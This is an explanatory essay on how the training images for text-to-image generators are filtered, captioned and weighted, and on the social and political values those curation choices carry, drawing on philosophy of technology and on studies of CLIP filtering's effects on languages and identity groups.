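# Social and Political Values in the Training Data of Image Generation Models

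## How training images for image generators are selected and described

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or FLUX, is a computer program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers build one by training a neural network on a very large collection of image-text pairs, in which the text is supposed to describe the picture. Most of these pairs come from the web, where many pictures are broken, repeated, obscene or badly labelled. Someone therefore has to curate the data, which means deciding which pairs to collect, which to drop, how often to show the rest to the network, and whether to rewrite the text.

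Some curation steps, such as removing truncated image files, are politically uncontroversial. But developers also filter images for quality and beauty, remove those they consider indecent, choose words to describe the people pictured, and set the proportions in which different subjects appear. Informed people disagree about these choices, and their disagreements are hard to follow without knowing what happens to an image between the web page and the finished model.

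### What a model learns from a pair

Most current systems are trained by adding noise to pictures. The software mixes a picture with random noise and gives the network the mixture along with the text, and the network estimates the direction from the noise back to the picture. *Mage-Flow* (2026), a Microsoft team's report on its small, freely downloadable image generator, describes one version of this method. In it, z is the picture in compressed numerical form, ε is the noise, and t is the share of noise, between 0 and 1. The network receives (1 − t)z + tε, and training penalises the squared difference between its output and z − ε. After many such corrections, the network can start from pure noise and a prompt and produce a new picture step by step.

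This procedure trains the network to match its data, with no separate standard for what the world ought to look like. If 1,000 training pairs carry the text "a wedding cake" and 900 of them show a white one, a well-trained network will draw a white cake about nine times in ten when given that text. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (Alibaba, 2025) notes that the model's training objective is equivalent to maximum likelihood, which means choosing the network that makes the training data most probable. A network that drew white cakes only half the time would fit the 1,000 pairs less well, so training moves it towards nine in ten. The network learns associations in the same way. If the cakes usually stand next to flowers, flowers will tend to appear in the output even when the prompt doesn't mention them. Real models match their data only roughly, partly because they generalise across similar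 texts and partly because common settings for generating pictures favour the typical case.

### From web page to training example

The two best documented datasets, from 2022 and 2023, show the early steps most clearly. LAION, a German non-profit, published the first. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) started with Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages collected since 2008. They searched the code of those pages for images with alt-text, a description attached to an image so that screen-reading software can read it aloud to blind users.

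Alt-text often fails to describe its image. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text and 10.9% of the rest had useless alt-text such as "blank". Search engines also use alt-text, so many site owners write it to improve their search ranking. *Models All The Way Down* (Buschek and Thorp) traces about 140 million image-text pairs in LAION-5B to Shopify, whose merchants have this incentive, and 72 million to SlidePlayer, a slide-sharing site that seems to generate alt-text automatically from the slides.

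Schuhmann and colleagues next removed texts of fewer than five characters and image files under 5 kilobytes. They also ran a classifier for sexual images, called an NSFW ("not safe for work") filter. They used it only to tag pictures, about 3% of the final set, and let users of the data decide whether to remove them. Most later developers remove such pictures before training.

The step that removed the most pairs relied on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns any picture into a list of numbers, a vector, and any text into another vector of the same length. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs so that a picture and its own text would point in similar directions and a picture and some other picture's text would not. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors a and b:

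cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is the sum of the vectors' entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. CLIP filtering keeps only the pairs whose score is above a chosen threshold.

This invented example uses vectors of length 1 with three numbers each, instead of CLIP's several hundred. A photograph of a red bicycle has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). On one web page, its alt-text is "red bicycle leaning on a wall", which has the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8), so the score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. On another page, the same photograph has the alt-text "free delivery on all orders", which has the vector (0.28, 0, 0.96), so the score is 0.6 × 0.28, or about 0.17. At a threshold of 0.28, only the first pair passes.

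Schuhmann and colleagues set the similarity cut-off at 0.28 for English texts and 0.26 for all others. This removed around 90% of some 50 billion image-text pairs and left 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion have English text. Buschek and Thorp estimate that someone looking at one of the remaining images every second as a full-time job would need 781 years to see them all. They also found that raising the cut-off by 0.01 would have removed another 937 million pairs, or 16% of those that remained.

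In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) set up a contest to compare ways of filtering training data. They extracted about 88 billion candidate pairs from Common Crawl, tried to download 40 billion and obtained 16.8 billion. An NSFW filter on both pictures and texts removed 19% of these. After removing near-copies of the images they meant to use as tests, they kept a random 12.8 billion pairs, blurred the faces and called the result CommonPool. Contestants pick a subset of CommonPool, and a standard program trains a new CLIP model on it and scores that model on 38 tasks. The organisers' own best entry, which included CLIP filtering, became DataComp-1B, with 1.4 billion pairs. All 38 tasks test whether a model can classify or retrieve existing pictures, not whether it can generate new ones, so success in the contest is at best indirect evidence that a filter suits an image generator.

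LAION recommended its dataset only for academic research, but Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of it. LAION's image-text pairs are still used. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset for training image generators, starts from 2.9 billion pairs, most of them from LAION and a similar collection, COYO, and keeps 103.8 million.

Current pipelines keep these early steps and add several more, though not always in the same order. Developers use a model to predict how much people would like each picture, and discard pictures whose predicted rating, called an aesthetic score, falls below a chosen threshold. They also remove duplicates, so that a stock photo copied by thousands of sites doesn't count thousands of times. The Microsoft team gives each picture a fingerprint that changes little when the picture is cropped or re-saved, groups pictures whose fingerprints have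 a cosine similarity above 0.9, and keeps the best one in each group.

In the next step, called recaptioning, a model that can interpret images writes new descriptions to replace the text found on the web. Microsoft's captions have four levels of detail, from a short phrase to an account of lighting and viewpoint. The Qwen team also kept some of the original web text because it names plants and cartoon characters that its captioning model could not identify.

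The last step before training is reweighting, which makes some examples count more than others. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (Baidu, 2026) describes sorting every picture into one of 10,000 categories. A category's weight depends on its size and its pictures' aesthetic scores, and within a category, higher-scoring pictures come up more often. The aesthetic score therefore affects both whether a picture is used in training and how often. The Qwen team reports that the training data for its 2025 model was about 55% "nature" (a catch-all class that includes objects, cities and food), 27% design, 13% people and 5% synthetic images of text.

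Training runs in stages, from small images to large ones, and the filters become stricter as the images get larger. Microsoft started with about 10 billion raw image-text pairs and kept roughly 1.3 billion after curation.

| | 256-pixel stage | 512-pixel stage | 1024-pixel stage | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs used | 1.2 billion | 600 million | 300 million | 150 million |
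| Lowest aesthetic score allowed | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Upper limit on watermark score | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Highest NSFW score allowed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning is a final round of ordinary training on the most strictly selected image-text pairs. It counts as curation because it still involves choosing images and texts.

### Who decides, and what they disclose

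Researchers working in the open made LAION-5B and DataComp, but data teams inside companies now make most of the decisions for the leading image generators, and they leave much of the judgement about individual pictures to other models. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of recent systems, describes a general move from simple rules to pipelines that use models. A few of those models recur across companies. Microsoft uses Alibaba's Qwen3-VL to write captions, and *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's team uses other Qwen models to annotate its images and remove captions that do not fit. Competitors' training data therefore reflects Alibaba's idea of a good description. Human experts still set the quality standard for the final tuning data of *JoyAI-Image* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD.

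How much outsiders can learn about the selection and description of training images varies widely. About training data, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* (2024), the description that accompanies the model, states only that training used "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data", which rules out almost nothing. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the company's earlier openness about LAION and suggests that growing scrutiny of LAION and of AI developers may have made companies cautious.

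The technical reports of 2025 and 2026 contain far more detail, but they tend to disclose different things. The Qwen team lists the filters it applied over seven stages of training, and does much the same for the successor model in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), but the data chapters of both reports omit the sources of the images. Baidu says only that its images come from an "internal data pool". Microsoft publishes its filtering thresholds, which is rare, but describes its sources only as large open-source datasets. NVIDIA names its sources, which together supply about 326 million image-text pairs and include Conceptual 12M and the Wikipedia-based WIT. It adds that an existing image generator produced another 48 million images. Much less information is available for closed commercial systems such as OpenAI's GPT-Image and Google's Nano Banana.

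Lawmakers have begun to require developers to disclose information about training data, though mostly about its sources. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official form. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summary's stated aims include helping people exercise their rights, especially in copyright and data protection. Black Forest Labs completed the form for its FLUX 3 model, published as *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). The company reports using more than a billion images and private data from suppliers under confidential agreements, but no large public dataset and no web crawling of its own. The form has a section on removing illegal content, but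 its instructions expressly exclude "data selection practices". A developer could therefore complete the form properly without revealing an aesthetic threshold or its intended mix of subjects.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, gave the FLUX 3 form a B for transparency and a C for usefulness in its *FLUX.3* evaluation (2026). The B is better than usual, since the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), which covers general-purpose models of every kind, reports mostly Cs for transparency.

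Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish documentation on their training data. This includes sources, content types and modifications, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The law requires "high-level" information but doesn't define the term and provides no compliance mechanism, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). Black Forest Labs published a statement under the law, *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), which is three short paragraphs long and refers to a "proprietary mix".

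### What happens after curation

After training a model on the selected pairs, most developers now train it further on preferences. Baidu shows its model two pictures for the same prompt, one that human annotators preferred and one that they rejected, and adjusts the model towards the preferred one. Microsoft uses about 20,000 prompts and no fixed pictures. Its model generates several candidates for each prompt, automatic graders score them, and training shifts the model towards the candidates with high scores. For prompts about visual appeal, the grader is a Qwen model with a written list of criteria such as lighting, composition and colour harmony.

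Other interventions leave the model unchanged. Baidu supplies a "Prompt Enhancer", a separate program that expands short requests before the image model receives them. If a user types "a kitchen", the enhancer may specify the light, the materials and the camera angle. Services can also refuse requests. Documentation for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows a reply with the message "Filter reason: prompt" in place of a normal result.

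These later steps make it harder to infer what a model was trained on from its pictures. Users of a commercial service see the combined effect of curation, preference training, prompt rewriting and filters, and usually cannot separate them. Open releases make this easier. People who run Baidu's model on their own machines can choose whether to use its enhancer, and Microsoft has released versions of Mage-Flow from before and after preference training, so outsiders can give both the same prompt and compare the results.

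## What it means for a curation decision to carry a contestable value

Suppose a developer wants an image generator to produce sharp pictures, so it drops every training picture less than 1,024 pixels wide. The pool includes 1,000 photographs of weddings in a rich city and 1,000 of weddings in a poor rural district, where more people have old or cheap phones. If 600 of the city photographs are wide enough but only 300 of the rural ones are, the rural district's share of the wedding pictures falls from a half to a third. The model will then tend to show city weddings more often when someone asks for "a wedding".

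A critic who says that the filter "has urban values" could mean that the developer prefers cities, that the filter favours city pictures whatever the developer wanted, that rural pictures pass less often, or that people in the rural district are worse off. These claims need different evidence, and some can be true while others are false.

### Intentions, tendencies, unequal effects and harms

An intended value is a good that a designer aims to promote. Here it is sharpness, and the evidence for it would be the developer's explanation or internal documents. A design can also serve a value that nobody intended. The width rule favours polished photographs over a broad record of how people live, and it would do so even if the developer had copied it from another project without considering its effects. Outsiders can detect this effect by running the rule on different collections of pictures.

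An unequal effect is a difference in outcome between groups, such as pass rates of 60% and 30%. Counting can establish the difference but not whether it matters. A rule might remove more photographs of birds than of buildings, and few people would mind. A harm is a setback to someone's interests. If a rural couple want a picture for their wedding invitation and the model keeps giving them hotel ballrooms, they may be slightly worse off, depending on what they wanted and whether a longer prompt would have helped. Harm can also occur without an unequal effect, as when a model treats all groups alike but harms a patient by reproducing their medical photograph.

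The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes draw part of this distinction in "Can Technology Embody Values?", a chapter in Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014). They distinguish the value designers intend, the value a thing embodies, and the value people realise when they use it. By their definition, a thing embodies a value if its designed features can contribute to that value in appropriate circumstances, and can do so because someone designed the thing for that value. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers design it to meet safety requirements and a sound dike protects the people behind it. A bread knife may contribute to health by helping people to eat, but it doesn't embody health because nobody designs it for that. A pacemaker so badly designed that it tends to kill its users doesn't embody the value of saving lives, even if its designers intended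 it to save them. An embodied value can also go unrealised, as when someone puts a speed bump, which is designed for safety, on a racetrack to make the driving more difficult.

By this definition, the width rule embodies sharpness if it works. The definition doesn't support the claim that the rule embodies a preference for city weddings, because nobody designed it for that. It doesn't rule the claim out either, since Van de Poel and Kroes present their conditions as sufficient and leave open whether they are necessary. Still, it is safer to say that the rule serves such a preference.

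*How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?* objects that tying a thing's values to its designers' intentions makes those values hard to know and leaves no room for them to change. It proposes using affordances instead, meaning the actions that a thing makes more likely in given circumstances. The objection has some force for training data, because outsiders can sometimes test a threshold but can rarely check the reasons behind it. Ignoring intentions altogether is also a problem, because a bread knife makes both slicing and stabbing easier, yet few people would say that it embodies values associated with both. Claims about curation usually need only state whether the evidence shows what the designer intended or what the design makes more likely.

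If the developer learns that photos of rural weddings pass half as often and keeps the rule, the gap is still not the developer's aim. But the developer can no longer treat it as an accident and has to justify accepting it.

The word "bias" often covers all of these notions. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum defined it more strictly in 1996, calling a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They count discrimination as unfair when it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or imposes a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. A systematic error without an unfair outcome is not bias in this sense, and neither is an unfair outcome that doesn't recur. Calling the filter biased therefore adds a moral judgement to the measured pass rates of 60% and 30%.

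Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted bias by origin. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices. If picture agencies mostly commission photographs of male surgeons, a faithful sample of their archives will repeat the pattern. Technical bias comes from technical constraints, and the width rule could be an example if the developer adopted it because the training program couldn't handle small pictures. Emergent bias arises in use, for instance when a publisher illustrates schoolbooks in one country with a generator built for advertisers in another. The remedy depends on the origin. The developer could recover the rural weddings by relaxing the width rule, but changing a filter can't supply photographs of female surgeons that were never taken.

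### Whether things can have values at all

In another chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's volume, Joseph Pitt defends the value neutrality thesis, which holds that technological artefacts do not have or contain values. The thesis implies that a training dataset has no values, although its developers do.

Pitt defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, by a person or a group, that motivates action. Artefacts endorse nothing and have no motives, so on this definition only people have values. The conclusion depends mostly on the definition, and Pitt acknowledges that simply stipulating that artefacts cannot have values would be cheating. People who say that a dike embodies safety don't mean that the dike has motives. Van de Poel and Kroes start instead from the idea that if something is valuable, people have reasons to respond to it positively, such as by protecting it or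 using it properly. A speed bump gives drivers a reason to slow down beyond the discomfort of the jolt, because its purpose is to make the street safer.

Pitt's next premise is that nobody can locate the value in the object. The example is a group of road bridges on Long Island. By Langdon Winner's disputed account, the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep buses, and the poor and Black New Yorkers who rode them, away from the beaches. A blueprint of such a bridge has one number for its height and another for the depth of the roadbed. Pitt asks how anyone could tell, in a principled way, that the height is one of Moses's values and the depth is not. One could ask the same about the number 1,024 in a developer's settings file.

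Van de Poel and Kroes agree that concrete alone has no moral value, but they hold that an artefact is a physical object with a function, which depends on what its designers meant it to do. A thing can also be valuable because of its relations to other things. A rare stamp is worth more than a common one because fewer copies survive, even though its rarity can't be seen in the paper. Likewise, the height of a bridge matters because of the height of buses and the designer's reason for choosing it. Van de Poel and Kroes conclude that if Winner's account is right, the bridges do embody racism, because Moses designed them to exclude people and they could do so.

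Pitt relies most on a different argument, that artefacts would contain too many values even if they could contain any. Every decision involves values, and making anything complex takes many decisions by designers, managers, manufacturers and marketers. Singling out one value would therefore be arbitrary and tell us little. This may well be true of a fighter jet, one of Pitt's examples. It is less convincing for a dataset, because developers can change one filter setting, leave the rest alone and count which pictures enter or leave. Such counts, including Buschek and Thorp's estimate for a higher CLIP cut-off, show what a setting favours, but not why someone chose it.

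Pitt also suspects that some people deny that artefacts are neutral to escape responsibility, blaming the machine for what they did with it. But on van de Poel and Kroes's account, a value enters an artefact through design, so a value found there can be traced to the designers.

The outcome of this argument matters little for judging curation, because Pitt places values in people's decisions and curation consists of decisions. A decision is value-laden if nobody can justify it without ranking some goods or harms above others. Someone who fully accepts the neutrality thesis can still ask whether the width rule ranks sharpness above coverage. This definition is narrower than Pitt's claim that every choice involves values. Deleting a truncated file, for example, requires no such ranking because the file contains nothing anyone would miss.

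### What a threshold implies about errors

According to the argument from inductive risk, even factual judgements, such as whether a given picture is pornographic, must involve rankings when they are uncertain and mistakes have consequences. Inductive risk, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

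Rudner set aside some weaker arguments, for example that scientists have personal leanings or choose which problems to study. Opponents can answer that a careful scientist suppresses such leanings, and that choosing a problem comes before the scientific work. The argument from inductive risk applies even to a scientist with no leanings. It is about justification rather than psychology. A developer who copies a threshold from someone else's code may never have thought about the consequences of errors, but anyone who tries to justify the threshold will have to.

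A filter makes the argument easy to put into numbers. Call an image "bad" if it belongs to the kind that the developer wants to remove, and let p be the probability that a given image is bad. Keeping a bad image costs m, and losing a good one costs g. If the developer keeps the image, the expected cost is p × m. If the developer discards it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × g. Discarding is better when

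p × m > (1 − p) × g, that is, when p > g / (g + m).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the developer doesn't need to express them in money or any other unit.

| Cost of keeping a bad image, as a multiple of the cost of losing a good one | Discard when the probability of "bad" is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

If a classifier accurately assigns each of 1,000 images a 0.2 probability of being bad, about 200 of them are bad and 800 are good. Suppose losing a good image does one unit of harm and missing a bad one does nine. Keeping all the images then does 200 × 9 = 1,800 units of harm and discarding them all does 800, so they should be discarded. If the two errors are equally bad, the classifier is just as accurate, but keeping the images does 200 units of harm and discarding them still does 800, so they should be kept.

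One can also work backwards from a threshold t, which is the best choice only for someone who considers a miss (1 − t)/t times as bad as a needless loss. The highest NSFW score that Microsoft's team allows is 0.1, which would imply that a miss is nine times as bad. But this holds only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the images scored 0.1 are bad. Many classifiers' scores rise with the probability that an image is bad but don't equal it. If only 2% of the images scored 0.1 were bad, the same threshold would imply that a miss is 49 times as bad.

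The formula also treats the loss of any good image as equally harmful. This is doubtful, since one more photograph of a cat adds almost nothing to a billion images, whereas one of the few photographs of a rare ceremony may add a good deal. A single threshold doesn't account for such differences.

### Leaving the threshold to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used Rudner's argument to conclude that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis and let each user judge how serious an error would be. The right threshold for accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious an error would be, which depends on what people will do with the result. A physician who wants to inoculate children and a veterinarian who wants to inoculate pet monkeys might both rely on the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence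 could be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all must fail one of the two users.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that to report a probability of 0.1 is to accept the hypothesis that it is 0.1, which also carries a risk of error. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for this view. Jeffrey also admitted that the proposal needs a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to follow in practice, and doesn't resemble ordinary science. Textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving a probability that they are true.

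LAION did roughly what Jeffrey recommended when it published its safety scores as metadata instead of filtering by them. This let users of the dataset choose which images to exclude. For example, a hospital illustrating patient leaflets could keep pictures that a toy company would drop.

But the choice was limited, because a safety score estimates the probability that a picture belongs to a category someone else has defined. If the people who labelled the classifier's training examples had counted breastfeeding as sexual, photographs of it would get high scores along with pornography, and no threshold would separate the two. Users also couldn't undo LAION's other decisions. They could apply a stricter CLIP cut-off than LAION's but not a looser one, because the dataset didn't include the pairs below LAION's cut-off. And a warning score is not enough for pictures that are illegal to distribute.

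The users whom LAION left to decide were mostly developers. People who type prompts into the finished generator come later, after one threshold has already shaped what the model learned. A service can then block more pictures, but nobody can lower the training threshold for a single request. The physician and the veterinarian in Jeffrey's example can act differently on the same report, but the hospital and the toy company can't do the same if they both rent the same model.

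Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), gives a more general reason why scientists who report only probabilities still make part of the decision. Scientists risk error long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method, decide which data are sound and interpret them. People who receive only the final result cannot reconsider those choices. In image curation, the choices include which pictures to label, what to tell the labellers and what to do when two labellers disagree. Douglas adds that scientists have authority, so other people act on what they report. Scientists who ignored the foreseeable consequences of error would be claiming exemption from responsibilities everyone else has.

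Douglas's main examples come from studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. A strict standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers, and a lax standard does the reverse. Only a better study, such as one with more animals, can reduce both kinds of error. Similarly, a better classifier makes fewer errors at every threshold, but someone still has to choose which threshold to use.

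Following Hempel, Douglas also holds that a value judgement is never evidence that a hypothesis is true. Values affect only how much evidence is enough. A developer who finds nudity offensive may therefore have a reason to set a lower threshold, but has no reason to report a higher probability that a picture contains nudity. Critics of a filter can check both the threshold and the probability, since an inflated probability is an error even for someone who shares the developer's values.

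In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion by looking at the form in which scientists must report their results to policymakers. The form matters for curation too, because a curator can express uncertainty by publishing scores but not by publishing only the filtered dataset, where each image is either included or not.

Philosophers have extended the argument to machine learning. Training a classifier means reducing the total penalty for its mistakes, so developers have to decide how heavily to penalise each kind of error. Setting equal penalties is also a ranking, because it treats the errors as equally bad. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that values can enter through the design of a program as well as through its data and the decisions based on its output. Part of Johnson's argument rests on underdetermination, the fact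 that the same evidence is compatible with many general rules. For instance, a thousand labelled examples of beach photographs and pornography do not determine how a classifier should label a photograph of a nude marble statue.

Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, replies that some arguments from underdetermination to values are too quick, because designers often have epistemic reasons (reasons concerned with truth) for preferring one learning method to another. But Sterkenburg agrees that other values enter when designers put those reasons into practice. In curation, for example, a developer may prefer one classifier because it is more accurate on new pictures, but someone has to decide which new pictures to test it on and how many statues to include.

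### From value-laden to contestable

The arguments so far support the conclusion that many curation decisions are value-laden, but they do not show that the values involved are contestable. A value is contestable if informed and reasonable people disagree about how to rank the goods or harms at stake.

Removing images of child sexual abuse from a dataset is value-laden, because it puts the protection of children above the completeness of the dataset, but it is hardly contestable. Removing all art-historical nudes is also value-laden, and people who understand the facts disagree about it. Some care more about keeping sexual pictures out of a general-purpose product, while others care more about a model's knowledge of painting and sculpture.

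Many disputes about filters are partly about facts. Two developers may disagree about the width rule because one doubts that it makes the output sharper. They could settle this by training one model with the rule and one without, then comparing the results. If they agree on the gain in sharpness but still disagree about whether it is worth losing 700 of the 1,000 rural wedding pictures, they rank the gain and the loss differently, and a better measurement won't settle that.

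An objection based on a mistake about how a filter works isn't informed, so it doesn't make the filter's value contestable. Silence doesn't prove agreement, since the people a filter affects may not know it exists. People may also be tempted to dismiss their opponents as unreasonable. Asking whether each side can point to a good or a harm that the other accepts as real partly guards against this. In the wedding case both sides can, because even people who prefer the rule would like the model to know about rural weddings. Someone who wanted to keep images of child abuse, by contrast, could point only to a slightly larger dataset.

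People who agree on a classifier's aim can still disagree about its threshold. Everyone may want it to catch pictures of child abuse but disagree about how many innocent family photographs from the beach or the bath they would give up to catch one more. A developer who believes that a single miss outweighs any number of lost photographs should set the threshold at zero, which would remove every picture with any chance of showing abuse. Hardly anyone would keep so little, so in practice developers trade one kind of error against the other, and the rate at which they do so can be contestable even when the aim is not.

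## Quality as agreement between image and text

Developers who use CLIP filtering treat a high CLIP score as a sign of quality. Gadre and colleagues found a picture of a bicycle paired with the text "IMG_2187.jpg" in the unfiltered DataComp pool. Hardly anyone would object to dropping a pair like that, but other cases are less clear.

A pair can get a low score because the text doesn't describe the picture, or because it describes the picture accurately but in a way that CLIP handles badly. OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, so an accurate caption in Thai can score lower than a vague one in English. A cut-off removes both kinds of pair, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

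Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, criticised this use of CLIP soon after LAION released LAION-400M, a forerunner of LAION-5B that used a cut-off of 0.3. They wrote two captions for a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. The caption that called her an astronaut scored 0.28, and the one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31, so only the sexist caption would have passed. For Barack Obama's official portrait, an accurate caption scored below 0.3, and one that called him an illegal president born in Kenya scored above it.

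The Collins example is weaker than it looks, because the housewife caption also mentions a smile and an orange jumpsuit, which are visible in the picture and may have raised its score. The Obama example is harder to explain by visible details, since a portrait doesn't show where someone was born. But critics invented the captions in both examples, so they don't show how often such errors happen on the web.

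Birhane and colleagues also objected that, in OpenAI's own tests, CLIP had put about 14% of pictures of Black people into categories for animals or criminals. Their other objection was that OpenAI's documentation ruled out every deployed use of CLIP, commercial or not. This restriction is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the filter works badly.

### Which pairs pass

Hong and colleagues measured the filter's effects on a much larger scale. They took 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's pool and applied its cut-off of 0.243, which keeps the highest-scoring 30%. They then compared pass rates between groups. The pool doesn't record who appears in the pictures, so they inferred the groups by searching the texts for words such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "woman", running face-analysis software on some of the pictures, detecting the language of the text and looking up where each website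 was based.

Texts with words such as "gay", "bisexual" or "transgender" passed much less often than texts with other identity words. Texts with "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate. Texts with "technology" or "career" passed more often if they mentioned men than if they mentioned women, and texts with "queen" or "valentines" showed the opposite pattern.

The team analyzed faces with Amazon's Rekognition software, which found exactly one face in about 11,000 of 100,000 pictures. There were 42.1% more faces classed as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more after. The female share of the faces fell from about 41% to 38%, a smaller change than those percentages suggest. In the youngest age groups, female faces were more common than male ones and passed the filter more often, while among older adults the reverse was true.

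The differences between languages were larger. English made up 35.5% of a sample of 100,000 texts and had the highest pass rate of any language, at 48%. Western European languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French had the next highest rates. If 30% of the whole sample passed, then about 20% of the non-English texts passed, and English made up about 57% of the texts that passed.

Websites showed a similar pattern. Most of the country domains with the highest pass rates were Western, and most of those with the lowest were non-Western. American and British news sites passed much more often than news sites elsewhere. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next type, so the filter gives extra weight to pictures offered for sale.

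### Exclusion amplification

Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases in which a group is already underrepresented in the raw data and the filter then removes its data at a higher rate. For two groups A and B, the arithmetic is:

ratio of A to B after filtering = ratio before × (pass rate of A / pass rate of B)

There were 1.421 male faces for every female face before filtering and 1.639 afterwards, so male faces passed the filter at about 1.15 times the rate of female faces. One such filter has a modest effect, but the effects of several multiply. If a developer applied five filters in a row with this gap, there would be about 2.9 male faces for every female face, and about a quarter of the faces would be female.

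Languages that were rarer in the raw data also tended to have lower pass rates, but race did not fit this pattern. To study race, the team compared the CLIP vector of each face with those of 597 people in the Chicago Face Database who had stated their own race and gender. About two thirds of the faces were classed as White, but these passed less often than faces classed as Latino or Black. Faces classed as Asian passed least often. The pass rate was 0.35 for faces classed as Black men and 0.29 for those classed as Black women. The filter therefore increased the proportion of Black faces in this sample, so CLIP filtering does not always work against minorities.

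The racial labels are also the least certain part of the study. They rely on the same CLIP model that does the filtering, so they show how CLIP groups faces, which may differ from how the people pictured would describe themselves. On photographs from the database that the team set aside for testing, the method gave the right race 90.6% of the time overall, but only 65% for Latina women.

### What could explain the gaps

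All the group labels in the study are inferred, and Hong and colleagues warn that the results describe these labels, not people's true identities. Rekognition has only two gender categories, and a word in a caption may have little to do with the person in the picture. The team dropped the words "black" and "white" from its analysis after finding that they mostly described clothes.

The pass rates also don't prove that showing someone from a particular group lowers a picture's score, because alt-text habits differ between websites. If many pictures of older women came from family blogs that use file names as alt-text, a filter that judged every caption perfectly would still remove a larger share of them. Stock-photo agencies tend to describe their pictures precisely because they sell them through search.

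One way to test for a cause would be to keep the picture and change a single word of its caption, such as replacing "gay couple" with "couple", across thousands of pairs. Birhane and colleagues did something similar, but with very few pictures and several words changed at once. Hong and colleagues left such tests to later work.

When Hong and colleagues looked only at English texts, the gap between Western and non-Western websites shrank. Some non-Western countries had high pass rates, but many others still had low ones, so language seems to explain part of the regional gap but not all of it.

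The reason a picture was removed doesn't change the dataset, but it matters when judging the filter. The filter serves its purpose when it removes a picture because the text is a file name, but not when it removes one because its accurate caption is in Thai, unless the developer wants an English-only model.

### Whether the filter had to favour English

A developer might argue that the lean towards English was unavoidable because CLIP was the best tool available and models trained on English text perform better. Several teams have tested this by training CLIP-style models on different selections of data.

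In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) compared models trained only on English image-text pairs to models trained on pairs in all languages. In one version of the multilingual data, they machine-translated all the text into English, so that any difference in results would come mostly from the pictures and what people wrote about them rather than from the language. Each model processed 10 billion pairs during training. The table shows each model's accuracy.

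| Test | English only | All languages, translated | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% | +5.6 |
| Naming household items from 63 countries (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 50.0% | +1.4 |
| Naming common objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.8% | +1.0 |
| Sorting pictures into ImageNet's categories | 70.4% | 68.2% | −2.1 |
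| Finding the right caption for a picture (COCO) | 59.3% | 54.0% | −5.3 |
| Finding the right picture for a caption (COCO) | 42.9% | 37.8% | −5.1 |

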